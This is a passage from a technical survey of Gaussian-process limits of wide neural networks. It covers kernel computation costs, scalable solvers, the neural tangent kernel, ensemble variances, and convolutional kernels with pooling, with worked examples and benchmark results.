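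The next step computes the n² entries of the kernel matrix. For 50,000 MNIST images, this took 90 to 140 seconds per layer on 64 processors. The matrix's 2.5 billion entries occupy 20 gigabytes at the usual double precision of eight bytes each.

The last step is solving the linear system, which takes time that grows as n³. This step took 180 to 220 seconds, including the predictions for 1,000 test images. The table below extends these timings to other sizes.

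| Training examples | Memory for the kernel matrix | Time for the solve |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.2 gigabytes | 0.2 seconds |
| 50,000 | 20 gigabytes | 200 seconds |
| 500,000 | 2 terabytes | 2.3 days |
| 5,000,000 | 200 terabytes | 6 years |

A Gaussian process with three hidden layers took roughly eight to eleven minutes on all of MNIST, without gradient descent or sampling. Choosing the settings could take much longer, since 900 such runs in succession would take five to seven days. Adlam and colleagues avoided this in 2023 by tuning on small subsets, such as 2,000 examples from a protein dataset of up to 284,000.

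Each prediction also takes more computation as the training set grows, which is not true of an ordinary network. For each new image, the method computes its covariance with all 50,000 training images, then uses about 1.25 billion operations to compute its variance. For 10,000 new images, the variances take 60% as many operations as the factorisation.

Storing the numbers in single precision would halve the memory, but neural kernel matrices are often *ill-conditioned*, meaning that some combinations of rows almost cancel, so small rounding errors cause large errors in the solution. Lee and colleagues set the noise variance to 10⁻¹⁰ and raised it tenfold whenever the factorisation failed. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* reports that numerical precision limits the performance of kernels beyond a critical dataset size. The problem also affects simpler kernels. In *Low-rank Low Precision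 Training of Gaussian Processes*, Poguntke, Oktay and colleagues (2026) fitted the settings of a squared exponential kernel in single precision on nine large datasets, but found that single precision can be inadequate for the exact predictive solve.

Until 2019, researchers also had to derive the kernel of each new architecture by hand, which Novak and colleagues say could take experienced people weeks or months. Their software library builds the kernel automatically from a description of the network.

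For a few thousand examples, all of this takes little compute. One application is Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses a model's mean and variance to choose the next experiment. Experiments are usually expensive, so the dataset stays small. *High-Dimensional Surrogate Modeling for Closed-Loop Learning of Neural-Network-Parameterized Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses an infinite-width kernel in this way to tune a controller with many parameters, because the posterior needs no sampling.

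### Larger datasets

*Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025), a dissertation, covers four ways to avoid the cubic scaling: representing the data with fewer points, approximating the kernel with random features, exploiting regular structure in the matrix, and solving the equations iteratively.

In 2023, Adlam and colleagues used conjugate gradients to reach five million examples. This method starts from a rough solution and improves it step by step. Each step only multiplies the kernel matrix by a vector, which takes n² operations and is easy to divide among many machines. If the equations are first transformed well, the method needs far fewer than n steps. On CIFAR-10, with 20 altered versions of each training image, a convolutional kernel reached 91.2% accuracy, then the highest for a pure kernel method.

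Computing the kernel was the most demanding step. For the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10, a squared exponential kernel takes less than one GPU minute to compute, and the convolutional kernel takes about 300 GPU hours. Methods for simple kernels save memory by recomputing entries as needed, which is impractical when each pass takes 300 GPU hours. Adlam and colleagues instead computed each entry once and stored the matrix on disk. For five million examples it took up about 100 terabytes, half the figure in the table above, because the matrix is symmetric and only half of it needs to be stored.

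This work scaled up the means but not the variances, which Adlam and colleagues set aside because they involve "additional challenges". Computing the mean requires solving one system of equations for each of the ten classes, and the solutions can be reused for every test image. The variance contains (K + s²I)⁻¹k(X, x), which differs for each new input x, so 10,000 test images require solving 10,000 systems instead of ten.

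Sampling avoids solving a separate linear system for each test input. It draws a random function from the prior and corrects it to fit the training data. This requires solving one system and gives a posterior sample at all test inputs. Rathore, Frangella and colleagues (2025), in *Turbocharging Gaussian Process Inference with Approximate Sketch-and-Project*, used 64 such samples to score uncertainty on datasets of up to 1.8 million examples. A standard deviation estimated from 64 samples has a standard error of about 9%. Rathore and colleagues also computed means for 331 million New York taxi rides, but did not have enough memory for the 64 samples. They used the squared exponential and related Matérn kernels, which are quick to recompute.

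At the largest scales, researchers condition each point only on a limited set of others, usually its nearest neighbours. *GraphGP* (2026) does this for nearly a billion points on a single GPU, to map the gas and dust between the stars. *The Theory and Practice of Highly Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (2026) develops the theory of such methods. (In this literature, NNGP stands for "nearest neighbour Gaussian process" and has nothing to do with neural networks.) A point's neighbours contain most of the relevant information in a star map, which has three dimensions, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Random inputs with that many dimensions all have nearly equal lengths and angles between them. A fully connected kernel depends only on those lengths and angles, so the nearest neighbours hardly stand out. Photographs are not random points, but success with maps is still weak evidence that these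 methods would work on them.

Of the methods that researchers have used to compute variances with infinite-width kernels, low-rank approximation takes the least computation. It approximates the whole matrix from the covariances with r selected examples, which reduces the computation for n training examples from order n³ to order nr². Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves (2026), in *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes*, used 500 selected examples and a kernel for networks with one hidden layer. Fitting and testing on 50,000 songs, to predict their year of release, took 2.3 seconds.

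The predictions were poor, however. The typical error was 11.6 years, slightly more than the standard deviation of the years, so always guessing the average year would have done about as well. The published scores imply an average predictive variance of about 0.28, or a standard deviation of about half a year, so the error bars were about 22 times too narrow. On a second dataset, the temperatures at which materials become superconducting, the predictions were much better than guessing the average, but the error bars were still about seven times too narrow. Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves attribute part of the error on the songs to the low-rank approximation.

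## 2018 to 2026: which variance a trained network has

The variances so far come from Bayesian averaging over all possible networks. A different formula gives the variance in predictions among very wide networks trained by gradient descent from different random initializations, and the two variances differ. This formula requires a second kernel, which *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced to describe training.

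### One gradient step

Write w for the list of all the network's weights and biases, and ∇f(x) for the gradient, the list of rates at which the output at x changes with each of them. Gradient descent on the squared error ½Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² changes the parameters in small steps, whose size depends on the *learning rate* η:

change in w = −η Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)

For a small step, the change in the output at any input x is approximately the dot product of ∇f(x) with the change in w:

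change in f(x) = −η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

The function Θ is the *neural tangent kernel*, or NTK. It measures how much a training step that corrects the output at x′ also changes the output at x.

Suppose there is one training input x with label 1, the network's output there is 0, and Θ(x, x) = 2. A new input x∗ has Θ(x∗, x) = 0.8. With η = 0.1, the first step raises f(x) by 0.2 and f(x∗) by 0.08. The remaining error is 0.8, so the second step raises them by 0.16 and 0.064. If the kernel stays the same, f(x∗) always moves 0.4 times as far as f(x). By the end of training f(x) has reached the label, so

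final f(x∗) = initial f(x∗) + 0.4 × (label − initial f(x))

For n training inputs X with labels y, the corresponding result is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X)Θ⁻¹(y − f₀(X))

where f₀ is the network before training and Θ without arguments is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between training inputs. The formula has the same form as the mean of a Gaussian process without noise, except that the prior mean is the random function f₀ instead of zero.

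### Why the kernel stops changing

In a real network the gradients depend on the parameters, so the kernel is random at the start and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that both effects disappear as the layers widen. At the start, the kernel is a sum over very many random parameters, and by the law of large numbers it converges to a fixed value. One can compute this value layer by layer, along with the NNGP kernel K of the untrained network:

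Θₗ(x, x′) = Kₗ(x, x′) + αE[φ′(u)φ′(v)]Θₗ₋₁(x, x′), starting from Θ₀ = K₀

The first term comes from the weights and bias of the last layer, and the second from all the earlier layers. For a ReLU the average E[φ′(u)φ′(v)] is (π − θ)/2π, as in the derivation of the ReLU kernel.

*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* uses a network with a single input number and one hidden layer to explain why training barely moves the kernel. Let

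f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ Vⱼφ(Wⱼx)

where all the weights start with variance 1. The output changes with Wⱼ at the rate Vⱼφ′(Wⱼx)x/√N, which is roughly 1/100 when there are 10,000 units. If each Wⱼ moves by about 1/100 in the helpful direction, the 10,000 contributions of about 1/10,000 each change the output by about 1. But moving Wⱼ by 1/100 hardly changes φ′(Wⱼx), so the gradients and the kernel stay almost the same. A wider network can fit the labels with even smaller movements. In the limit, the output changes by as much as the labels require while no individual hidden unit changes at all.

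This is the *fixed-kernel regime*, or lazy training. It depends on several conditions and excludes feature learning, which matters for the networks people use. A later section examines this limitation.

The first is the factor 1/√N in front of the sum. The earlier derivation instead gave the weights a variance proportional to 1/N, which makes no difference to an untrained network but changes the size of the gradients. With such weights, a learning rate inversely proportional to the width gives similar behaviour. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2025) reports that using this same rate for every parameter leaves the first layer and the biases untrained in the limit.

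The learning rate η must also be small. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, set the threshold at 2 divided by the sum of the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the matrix Θ. In the one-point example both are 2, so the threshold is 0.5. Each step in that example multiplies the error by 1 − 2η, so the error would grow if η were above 1.

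Lee, Xiao and colleagues also assumed squared loss, a fixed training set and an invertible kernel matrix. They compared a network with its linear approximation, in which the gradients keep their initial values. They proved that, for any fixed depth, the largest gap between the two during training shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N as the width N grows.

Their experiments agree with this. They trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps, and the relative change in the kernel fell roughly as 1/N. Jacot and colleagues, using a different task, saw the kernel grow noticeably within 200 steps at width 500 and stay almost fixed at width 10,000. Lee, Xiao and colleagues found that the gap between a network and its linear approximation grows with the size of the training set, so the required width depends on the amount of data.

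### How much trained networks disagree

In the formula for the trained network, only f₀ is random. It is a Gaussian process with kernel K, and the trained output is a fixed number plus a weighted sum of its values:

f(x) = Θ(x, X)Θ⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − Θ(x, X)Θ⁻¹f₀(X)]

A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian values is Gaussian, so across random starts the trained outputs are Gaussian too. Lee, Xiao and colleagues give the mean and variance:

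mean = Θ(x, X)Θ⁻¹y

variance = K(x, x) + Θ(x, X)Θ⁻¹KΘ⁻¹Θ(X, x) − 2Θ(x, X)Θ⁻¹K(X, x)

This is the variance of a deep ensemble with infinitely many infinitely wide members. It is zero at the training inputs, where all members fit the labels exactly. Elsewhere it measures how much of the members' initial disagreement remains after training. Like the variance of an ordinary Gaussian process, it does not depend on the labels.

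Lee, Xiao and colleagues tested the formula on 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 tanh units, trained on 128 examples. At inputs interpolated between two training images, the mean and variance of the 100 outputs matched the predictions throughout training. The Bayesian posterior under K was similar but visibly different. Jacot and colleagues found that the outputs of ten networks of width 50, trained on four points on a circle, had roughly the predicted spread.

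The formula applies to complete training. If training stops earlier, the disagreement has had less time to shrink. In the one-point example, suppose K(x, x) = K(x∗, x∗) = 1 and K(x∗, x) = 0.5. The variance at x∗ starts at 1 and has fallen to 0.84 when training has removed half of the error at x.

Computing the ensemble variance also takes more work than computing a posterior variance. It requires both kernel matrices, although only Θ needs to be factorised. After that, each test input takes about 2n² operations instead of n²/2. The user still trains no networks, but the computation still grows with the cube of the number of training examples.

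### Three variances for one training point

There are now three candidates for the variance at a new input: the Bayesian posterior variance under K, the variance of the infinite ensemble, and the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with prior kernel Θ.

We can compare them in the one-point example, with a noise-free label at x. Each kernel has the same value at x∗ as at x, so K(x∗, x∗) = 1 and Θ(x∗, x∗) = 2.

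| Variance at x∗ | Calculation | Result | Mean for a label of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior under K | 1 − 0.5²/1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Infinite ensemble | 1 + 0.4² × 1 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.4 |
| Gaussian process with kernel Θ | 2 − 0.8²/2 | 1.68 | 0.4 |

The ensemble has the same mean as the Gaussian process with kernel Θ, but its variance is almost the same as the posterior variance under K. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) proved that the ensemble's variance is always at least the Bayesian posterior variance under K and at most the variance of the Gaussian process with kernel Θ.

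The example shows both inequalities. Every method here predicts f(x∗) by multiplying the value at x by some constant c. If the function has covariance K, the variance of f₀(x∗) − c·f₀(x) is 1 − c + c², which is smallest at c = 0.5, the value Bayesian conditioning uses. Gradient descent uses c = 0.4, because Θ determines how a correction at x spreads. The difference of 0.1 adds 0.1² × 1 = 0.01 to the variance.

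The third variance is larger because Θ equals K plus the contribution of the earlier layers. That contribution is 1 at each input and 0.3 between the two inputs. With the multiplier 0.4, it adds 1 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4² = 0.92 to the ensemble's 0.76, for a total of 1.68.

The choice between the first two variances hardly matters in shallow networks but matters more with depth. For the two orthogonal inputs from the section on depth, in a ReLU network with L hidden layers, α = 2 and no biases, the prior variance is 2 under K at any depth. It is 2(L + 1) under Θ, since each layer of parameters contributes 2. The table gives the three variances at one input after observing a noise-free label at the other.

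| Hidden layers | Bayesian posterior under K | Infinite ensemble | Gaussian process with kernel Θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.85 | 3.90 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 1.50 | 7.44 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.10 | 19.80 |

With ten hidden layers, the same single label removes 76% of the prior variance under K, 45% of the ensemble's initial variance and 10% of the prior variance under Θ. The variance in the third column grows with depth mostly because the prior variance does, so anyone using it needs to rescale it to suit the labels.

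### Why the ensemble's variance is not a posterior

A Bayesian posterior comes from one prior, which determines both the mean and the variance for every training set. We can check whether any Gaussian prior reproduces the ensemble. With one training point, the ensemble's mean at x∗ is the label times Θ(x∗, x)/Θ(x, x). A prior that gives this mean for every pair of inputs must have a kernel proportional to Θ. In the example, the multiple that gives the ensemble's variance is 0.76/1.68 = 0.45.

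Another test input has zero covariance with x under both kernels. The label at x provides no information about it, so the ensemble's variance there is 1 and the variance under Θ is 2. The multiple would have to be 0.5 here. No single prior gives both variances, so the ensemble's spread is not the posterior variance of any Gaussian process.

The exception is a network for which K and Θ are proportional, such as a linear network without biases. Lee, Xiao and colleagues point out that if one trains only the last layer and leaves the others at their random values, the tangent kernel is K itself. Each trained network is then a sample from the posterior under K, but its hidden layers learn nothing, even at finite width.

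### Adding the missing randomness

He and colleagues found a way to train all the layers and still get a posterior. An untrained network's output has covariance K, but training spreads corrections according to Θ. The difference Θ − K is randomness that the earlier layers would have to contribute at the start for the two to match. He and colleagues add it by hand, to each member of the ensemble separately:

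1. Draw the initial parameters w₀ as usual.
2. Draw a second, independent set of random parameters and set those of the last layer to zero. Call the result w∗.
3. Define the function δ(x) = ∇f(x)·w∗, using the gradient at w₀. In the limit, δ is a Gaussian process with kernel Θ − K and is independent of f₀.
4. Train f(x) + δ(x) on the labels, changing only the parameters of f.

The sum starts as a Gaussian process with kernel Θ. Because δ stays fixed, it does not affect the gradients, and training still spreads corrections according to Θ. After training, the sum is therefore a sample from that process's posterior. In the one-point example, δ raises the ensemble's variance from 0.76 to 1.68. To allow for noisy labels, each member trains on labels with its own added noise, with a penalty on how far its parameters move from their initial values. Including δ(x) takes little more computation than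 an ordinary ensemble.

He and colleagues tested the method on the curve y = x sin x, using 20 training points in two clusters and networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. The modified ensemble's error bars matched those from the formula for kernel Θ, while an ordinary ensemble was overconfident away from the data.

He and colleagues trained on flight-delay data from the first 700,000 flights of 2008 and tested on flights from later in the year. The modified ensembles did slightly worse than ordinary ones on the flights right after the training period and better on the later ones. On MNIST, ensembles of ten modified networks had an error rate about 0.2 percentage points higher than ordinary ensembles. But when the test images also included letters, which the networks had never seen, the modified ensembles' confident predictions were wrong less often. The two kinds of ensemble showed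 no clear difference in this respect when they used convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on both CIFAR-10 images and photographs of house numbers.

A larger variance helps when the test data differ from the training data and hurts otherwise. He et al. found that the scale of Θ relative to the labels could shift this tradeoff. The theorem that orders the three variances does not establish which is right for a given dataset, because no prior here is exactly true.

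### Getting the mean or the variance from fewer networks

One network is enough if only the posterior mean is needed. A single wide trained network equals the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with kernel Θ, no noise, and prior mean f₀. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues proved that adding a penalty of (s²/2)|w − w₀|² to the training loss gives the posterior mean for labels with noise variance s². They also shift the network's output so that training starts from a prior mean of the user's choice instead of the random f₀. The result then no longer depends on the random initialization. This gives the mean without averaging over an ensemble or inverting a kernel matrix, but the shifted network gives no variance.

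The variance formula does not contain the labels, so the initial disagreement between networks shrinks in the same way whatever they learn. They can therefore be trained to match a random function instead of the labels. *Random network distillation* does this with two networks. One keeps its random weights, and the other trains to imitate it on the training inputs. The squared difference between their outputs at a new input indicates how unfamiliar that input is.

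Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that in the infinite-width limit, half the expected squared difference equals the ensemble's variance. In the one-point example, the difference between two untrained networks has covariance 2K, so after training its variance at x∗ is 2 × 0.76 = 1.52.

One pair of networks gives a single random draw of this difference. In practice the networks have several outputs, which are independent in the limit even though they share hidden layers. With ten outputs, the variance estimate has the same distribution as the sample variance of eleven separately trained networks, so the estimated standard deviation has a relative error of about 22%. Zanger and colleagues also construct a different random target for which the errors follow the Bayesian posterior under Θ. *Contextual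 Similarity Distillation* (2025) also aims to estimate an ensemble's variance from a single model.

Using one network with ten outputs in place of ten separate networks saves computation, but it relies on real networks behaving as the infinite-width limit predicts. At finite width, the outputs share learned features, so together they may contain less information than ten separate networks.

### Classification

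Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, the negative log-likelihood of the correct class under the softmax. The softmax assigns probability 1 to a class only when its score is infinitely far above the others. If the labels are entirely certain, the scores and parameters therefore keep growing, and the network eventually leaves the fixed-kernel regime. Lee, Xiao and colleagues had already found that the linear approximation to the network became much less accurate late in training with this loss.

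*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) gives two ways to keep the tangent kernel fixed for the scores before the softmax. The first penalizes the distance between the parameters and their starting values. The second is *label smoothing*, which gives every class a small positive target probability so that the best scores are finite. The tangent kernel of the probabilities still changes.

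In one test, a four-layer network learned to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. Its kernel diverged with ordinary labels. With label smoothing it converged, but only after changing noticeably, and with a penalty of strength 0.01 it stayed almost constant.

With the penalty, the trained network in the limit is the function g that minimises the cross-entropy plus a term for the squared distance between g and f₀, measured using the kernel Θ. Up to a constant, this sum is the negative log of a posterior density under a Gaussian process prior with mean f₀ and kernel Θ, so g is the most probable function, or *maximum a posteriori* estimate. Each network in the ensemble is therefore the most probable function under a different prior mean, its own random initial function.

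The one-point example shows how this produces a spread. Suppose that there are two classes, that the label at x is the first class, and that one score z determines its probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With Θ(x, x) = 2 and a penalty of strength 1, training minimises

log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) + (z − f₀)²/4

| Score at the start, f₀ | Score after training, z | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
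| 0 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.80 |

The rows differ only because their starting scores differ. A Bayesian would instead fix one prior mean, say 0, and weight every score by its posterior probability. The most probable score would be 0.67, but the posterior would also include scores that no ensemble member would reach from a start of 0.

Drawing starting functions from the Gaussian process with kernel K and solving the minimisation for each gives the ensemble's distribution without training the networks. In the 2026 experiments, this distribution closely matched that of networks trained from different starts.

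A Gaussian approximation to this distribution has the same mean as the Laplace approximation to the posterior under Θ, but a smaller variance. The variance would still be smaller if the starting functions had covariance Θ, as in the method of He and colleagues. In both classification and regression, an ordinary ensemble is more confident than the Gaussian process with the same mean.

### How far a finite trained network is from the limit

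All these variances describe infinitely wide networks. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan, 2025) bounds the error at finite width for networks with one hidden layer. The error is the *Wasserstein distance* between the distribution of the trained output over random initializations and the Gaussian limit. This distance is the smallest root mean square gap that can be achieved by pairing draws from the two distributions. Their standard deviations differ by at most this distance, so the bound also limits the error in the error bars.

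For N hidden units and a fixed training time, the squared distance is at most a constant times log N/N. The bound on the distance is therefore proportional to √(log N/N), which falls from 0.083 for 1,000 units to 0.030 for 10,000, a factor of about 2.7.

The constant in the bound can be large. One term in the squared bound has the cube of the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix Θ in its denominator, so halving that eigenvalue multiplies the term by eight. Two nearly identical training inputs make the smallest eigenvalue close to zero, and large datasets often contain such pairs. Another term grows as the eighth power of the training time, though extra width compensates for this growth as long as the training time grows no faster than some power of the width.

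The theorem requires a bounded nonlinearity with a bounded slope, such as tanh or the sigmoid, so it does not cover the ReLU. Mosig García and colleagues expect it to extend to ReLU units and deeper networks. They also suspect that the true rate is faster, because the squared distance before training shrinks as 1/N². They trained 10,000 networks at each of several widths from 2 to 256 on a single training point, and the distance fell steadily as width increased. This supports the rate, but one training point is the easiest case.

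Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, found a much larger gap. They generated 1,000 data points with 15 input variables from a Gaussian process with kernel Θ, then trained networks with hidden layers of 10,000 units on two thirds of the points. The typical test error was 0.207 with one hidden layer and 0.192 with two, compared with 0.063 for regression with the matching kernels. They conclude that the equivalence between trained networks and kernel regression does not hold well in practice.

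Part of this gap is expected even in the limit, since a single network also has random error left over from its initialization. The kernel regression here uses the true prior, so its mean squared error, 0.063² = 0.004, is about the average posterior variance under Θ. He and colleagues' ordering means the ensemble's variance cannot be larger. A fully trained, infinitely wide network with this kernel should therefore have a typical error of at most √(0.004 + 0.004) = 0.09, less than half of what Liu and colleagues measured.

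The rest must come from finite width or incomplete training, and the experiment does not separate the two. Incomplete training is a plausible cause because, as Jacot and colleagues showed, the error shrinks along each eigenvector of the kernel at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. For 512 MNIST digits, the largest eigenvalue was about 59 times the third largest, so the third component of the error takes about 59 times as long to learn as the first, and later ones take longer still. The training lasted 3,000 or 6,000 passes through the data, which may not have been enough for the components with the smallest eigenvalues.

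Liu and colleagues also ran the regression with the kernel K of the untrained network. The error was 0.0634 with K and 0.0629 with Θ. The two kernels gave nearly the same predictions, although their variances can differ severalfold, so test accuracy is a poor guide to which variance to use.

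## 2018 to 2020: kernels for convolutional image networks

The kernels K and Θ described so far belong to fully connected networks, so they contain no information about which pixels are neighbours. Networks for photographs usually have *convolutional* layers, which consist of many small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels. Each filter slides over the image and computes a weighted sum at every position, using the same weights each time. The resulting grid of numbers is a *channel*. This *weight sharing* makes the layer *translation equivariant*, so if the image shifts by three pixels, every channel shifts by three pixels too.

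Two groups derived the Gaussian process limit of convolutional networks at about the same time. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, studied the effects of weight sharing and pooling. Garriga-Alonso, Rasmussen and Aitchison (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Networks as Shallow Gaussian Processes*, looked for a kernel that is quick to compute.

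### One convolutional step

To keep the notation short, take one-dimensional images, so that a position p is a single number, and filters that cover q neighbouring positions. The weighted sum in channel i at position p is

zᵢ(x, p) = bᵢ + Σⱼ Σᵣ Wᵢⱼᵣ φ(zⱼ(x, p + r))

where j runs over the N channels of the previous layer and r over the q places within the filter. The weights are independent, with mean zero and variance α/(Nq), and the bias has variance β.

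For convolutional networks, the limit takes the number of channels N to infinity while the image size stays fixed. The argument for fully connected layers carries over, with channels in place of hidden units. Each channel of the previous layer contributes a list of numbers, one for every position in every image, so the values at all positions in all images become jointly Gaussian. The kernel takes two images and two positions as inputs.

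To find the kernel, multiply zᵢ(x, p) by zᵢ(x′, p′) and average over the random weights. Every term of the product contains two weights. The average is zero unless they are the same weight, which requires the same previous channel and the same place r in the filter. This leaves

Kₗ(x, p; x′, p′) = β + (α/q) Σᵣ E[φ(uᵣ)φ(vᵣ)]

where uᵣ is the previous layer's process at position p + r in x, and vᵣ is the same process at position p′ + r in x′. The average E is the same two-dimensional integral as before, so the ReLU formula still applies. In the first layer, products of pixel values take its place.

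Both positions move by the same r, so the displacement between them is the same in every layer. For example, the covariance between positions 5 and 9 depends only on covariances between positions four apart in the layer below, and the covariance between matching positions (p = p′) depends only on matching positions in that layer.

Novak and colleagues proved that the limit holds when all layers gain channels at the same time, whatever their growth rates. Their conditions on φ are weaker than those of Matthews and colleagues and allow φ to be exponential.

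### Without pooling, weight sharing has no effect

A classifier has to turn the last grid of numbers into one score per class. The simplest way is *flattening*, which gives every position in every channel its own output weight. Output weights at different positions are independent, so products between different positions average to zero. With d positions, the kernel between two images is

K(x, x′) = β + (α/d) Σₚ E[φ(u)φ(v)]

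where u and v are the last layer's process at the same position p in x and x′. Only matching positions appear here, and these depend only on matching positions all the way down to the pixels.

A *locally connected* network is a convolutional network without weight sharing, so each position has its own independent filter. Values at different positions then have zero covariance, which is generally not true in a convolutional network. The derivation above still holds at matching positions because it does not depend on how filters at different positions are related. With flattening, the two networks therefore have the same kernel, as Novak and colleagues showed, and their posterior means and variances are identical for every dataset.

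In a finite convolutional network with flattening, the contributions of different positions to the output are uncorrelated but still dependent, because they come from the same filters. In the infinite-width limit they are jointly Gaussian, so being uncorrelated makes them independent. The network therefore has the same limit as a locally connected one, which is not translation equivariant, so translation equivariance cannot affect the predictions of the infinitely wide Bayesian network. The recursion for the tangent kernel Θ has the same structure, so weight sharing has no effect on that kernel either.

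Trained finite networks seem to benefit from weight sharing. On CIFAR-10, the best Gaussian process without pooling classified 67.1% of the test images correctly. Among convolutional networks without pooling that fitted every training image, the best reached 66.7% with a small learning rate, while the best ReLU network reached 75.2% with a large one. Novak and colleagues saw no such gap for fully connected or locally connected networks, and they conjecture that equivariance helps explain the gap for convolutional ones. If they are right, the Gaussian process gives the variance of a network that lacks one of the main advantages of trained convolutional networks.

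### A 32-layer kernel at low cost

The same property makes the kernel quick to compute. For a pair of images, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues need only two variances and one covariance at each position. A convolution updates these numbers from layer to layer, so computing the kernel for one pair is similar to running one image through a network with a single filter per layer.

They also derived the kernel for *residual* networks, in which *skip connections* add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. The two outputs are independent Gaussian processes, so their kernels add.

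On MNIST, the kernel of a 32-layer residual network misclassified 0.84% of the 10,000 test images, compared with 1.21% for the fully connected process of Lee and colleagues. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues took the kernel's settings from a published architecture and did not tune them. A trained residual network misclassified 0.41%.

Computing the kernel matrices took 3 hours and 40 minutes on two GPUs, or roughly 10 microseconds of GPU time per pair of images. Solving the linear system and making the predictions took 43 seconds on one GPU.

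Garriga-Alonso and colleagues checked whether the limit describes networks of ordinary size by sampling 10,000 random 32-layer residual networks at each of several widths. With about 100 channels in the first layer, the output distribution closely matched the Gaussian limit. The variances and covariances already matched well with 30 channels. Typical residual networks have 64 to 192 channels in their first layers, so the limit describes their outputs before training reasonably well.

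### Average pooling brings position pairs back

Most image classifiers do not flatten the last grid. They average each channel over all positions, a step called *global average pooling*, and then give each channel one output weight. The kernel becomes

K(x, x′) = β + (α/d²) Σₚ Σₚ′ E[φ(u)φ(v)]

where u is the process at position p in x and v is the process at position p′ in x′. Every pair of positions now counts. In a locally connected network the pairs at different positions add nothing, so pooling brings no benefit there. In a convolutional network they contain the effect of the shared weights.

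Two images show how much this matters for the variance. Each is black (all zeros) except for one bright pixel, and the two bright pixels are ten columns apart, away from the edges. The network has one convolutional layer of 3 × 3 filters, ReLU units and no biases. Wherever a filter covers the bright pixel of one image, it covers only black pixels in the other. With flattening, every product at matching positions is therefore zero, so the covariance is zero and a label for one image does not reduce the variance at the other. With global average pooling, the sum over pairs of positions has the same terms for the two images as for either image with itself. Their correlation is therefore 1, and a noise-free label for one image removes all the variance at the other.

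Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, proved a general version of this result for images that wrap around at the edges. The pooled kernel gives the same predictions as the flattened kernel trained on every shifted copy of every image. For 50,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels, the flattened kernel would need 51 million examples, while the pooled kernel matrix has only 50,000 rows.

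The theorem covers only the mean, and the variances differ. The flattened process is the sum of its average over all shifts of the input, which is the pooled process, and an independent remainder that describes how the output changes when the image shifts. Training the flattened kernel on all the shifted copies leaves some variance in both parts. The pooled kernel has no remainder, so its variance is never larger. Using the pooled kernel means assuming from the start that shifting an image cannot change its label.

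### What pooling costs

A 32 × 32 pixel image has 1,024 positions, so each pair of images needs 1,024 covariances per layer with flattening and 1,024², or about a million, with pooling.

The documentation of the Neural Tangents library by Novak and colleagues includes timings for a network with 21 convolutional layers. On one V100 GPU in single precision, computing one entry of the tangent kernel takes 0.0047 milliseconds with flattening and 2.7 milliseconds with pooling. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images and thus 1.8 billion pairs, so the whole kernel would take about 2.3 GPU hours with flattening and 1,350 with pooling.

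In 2018, Novak and colleagues considered the exact pooled kernel impractical and estimated it by sampling. They drew M random networks with n channels each, passed all the images through every network, and averaged the products of the activations over channels and networks. This method requires neither training the networks nor storing a million covariances for each pair of images. The variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/(Mn), so quadrupling the number of networks halves the typical error. A finite n also biases the estimate, but the bias was small in their tests.

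Sampling distorts the predictive variance more than the kernel entries. The estimated kernel is that of a linear model with Mn random features. If there are fewer features than training images and the labels have no noise, the labels generally determine every coefficient. The predictive variance is then zero for every input, however unfamiliar. With 50,000 training images, one therefore needs far more than 50,000 features. Novak and colleagues saw a related drop in accuracy when the number of sampled products was about equal to the rank of the kernel matrix, because the matrix became ill-conditioned.

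### The exact tangent kernel with pooling

In 2019, Arora, Du and colleagues showed in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* that the exact computation is feasible. They derived the tangent kernel for convolutional ReLU networks and wrote GPU code that tracks all the position pairs. The time still grows with the square of the number of images, the square of the number of positions, and the depth, but they computed the kernel on all of CIFAR-10 for networks of up to 21 layers. They found that kernels sampled from networks of practical size were much less accurate than the exact ones.

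The table gives the test accuracy of the kernels and of finite networks with the same architecture. The finite networks were trained without data augmentation or *batch normalisation*, which rescales each channel using the other images in the training batch.

| Layers | Network, flattening | Kernel, flattening | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
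| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

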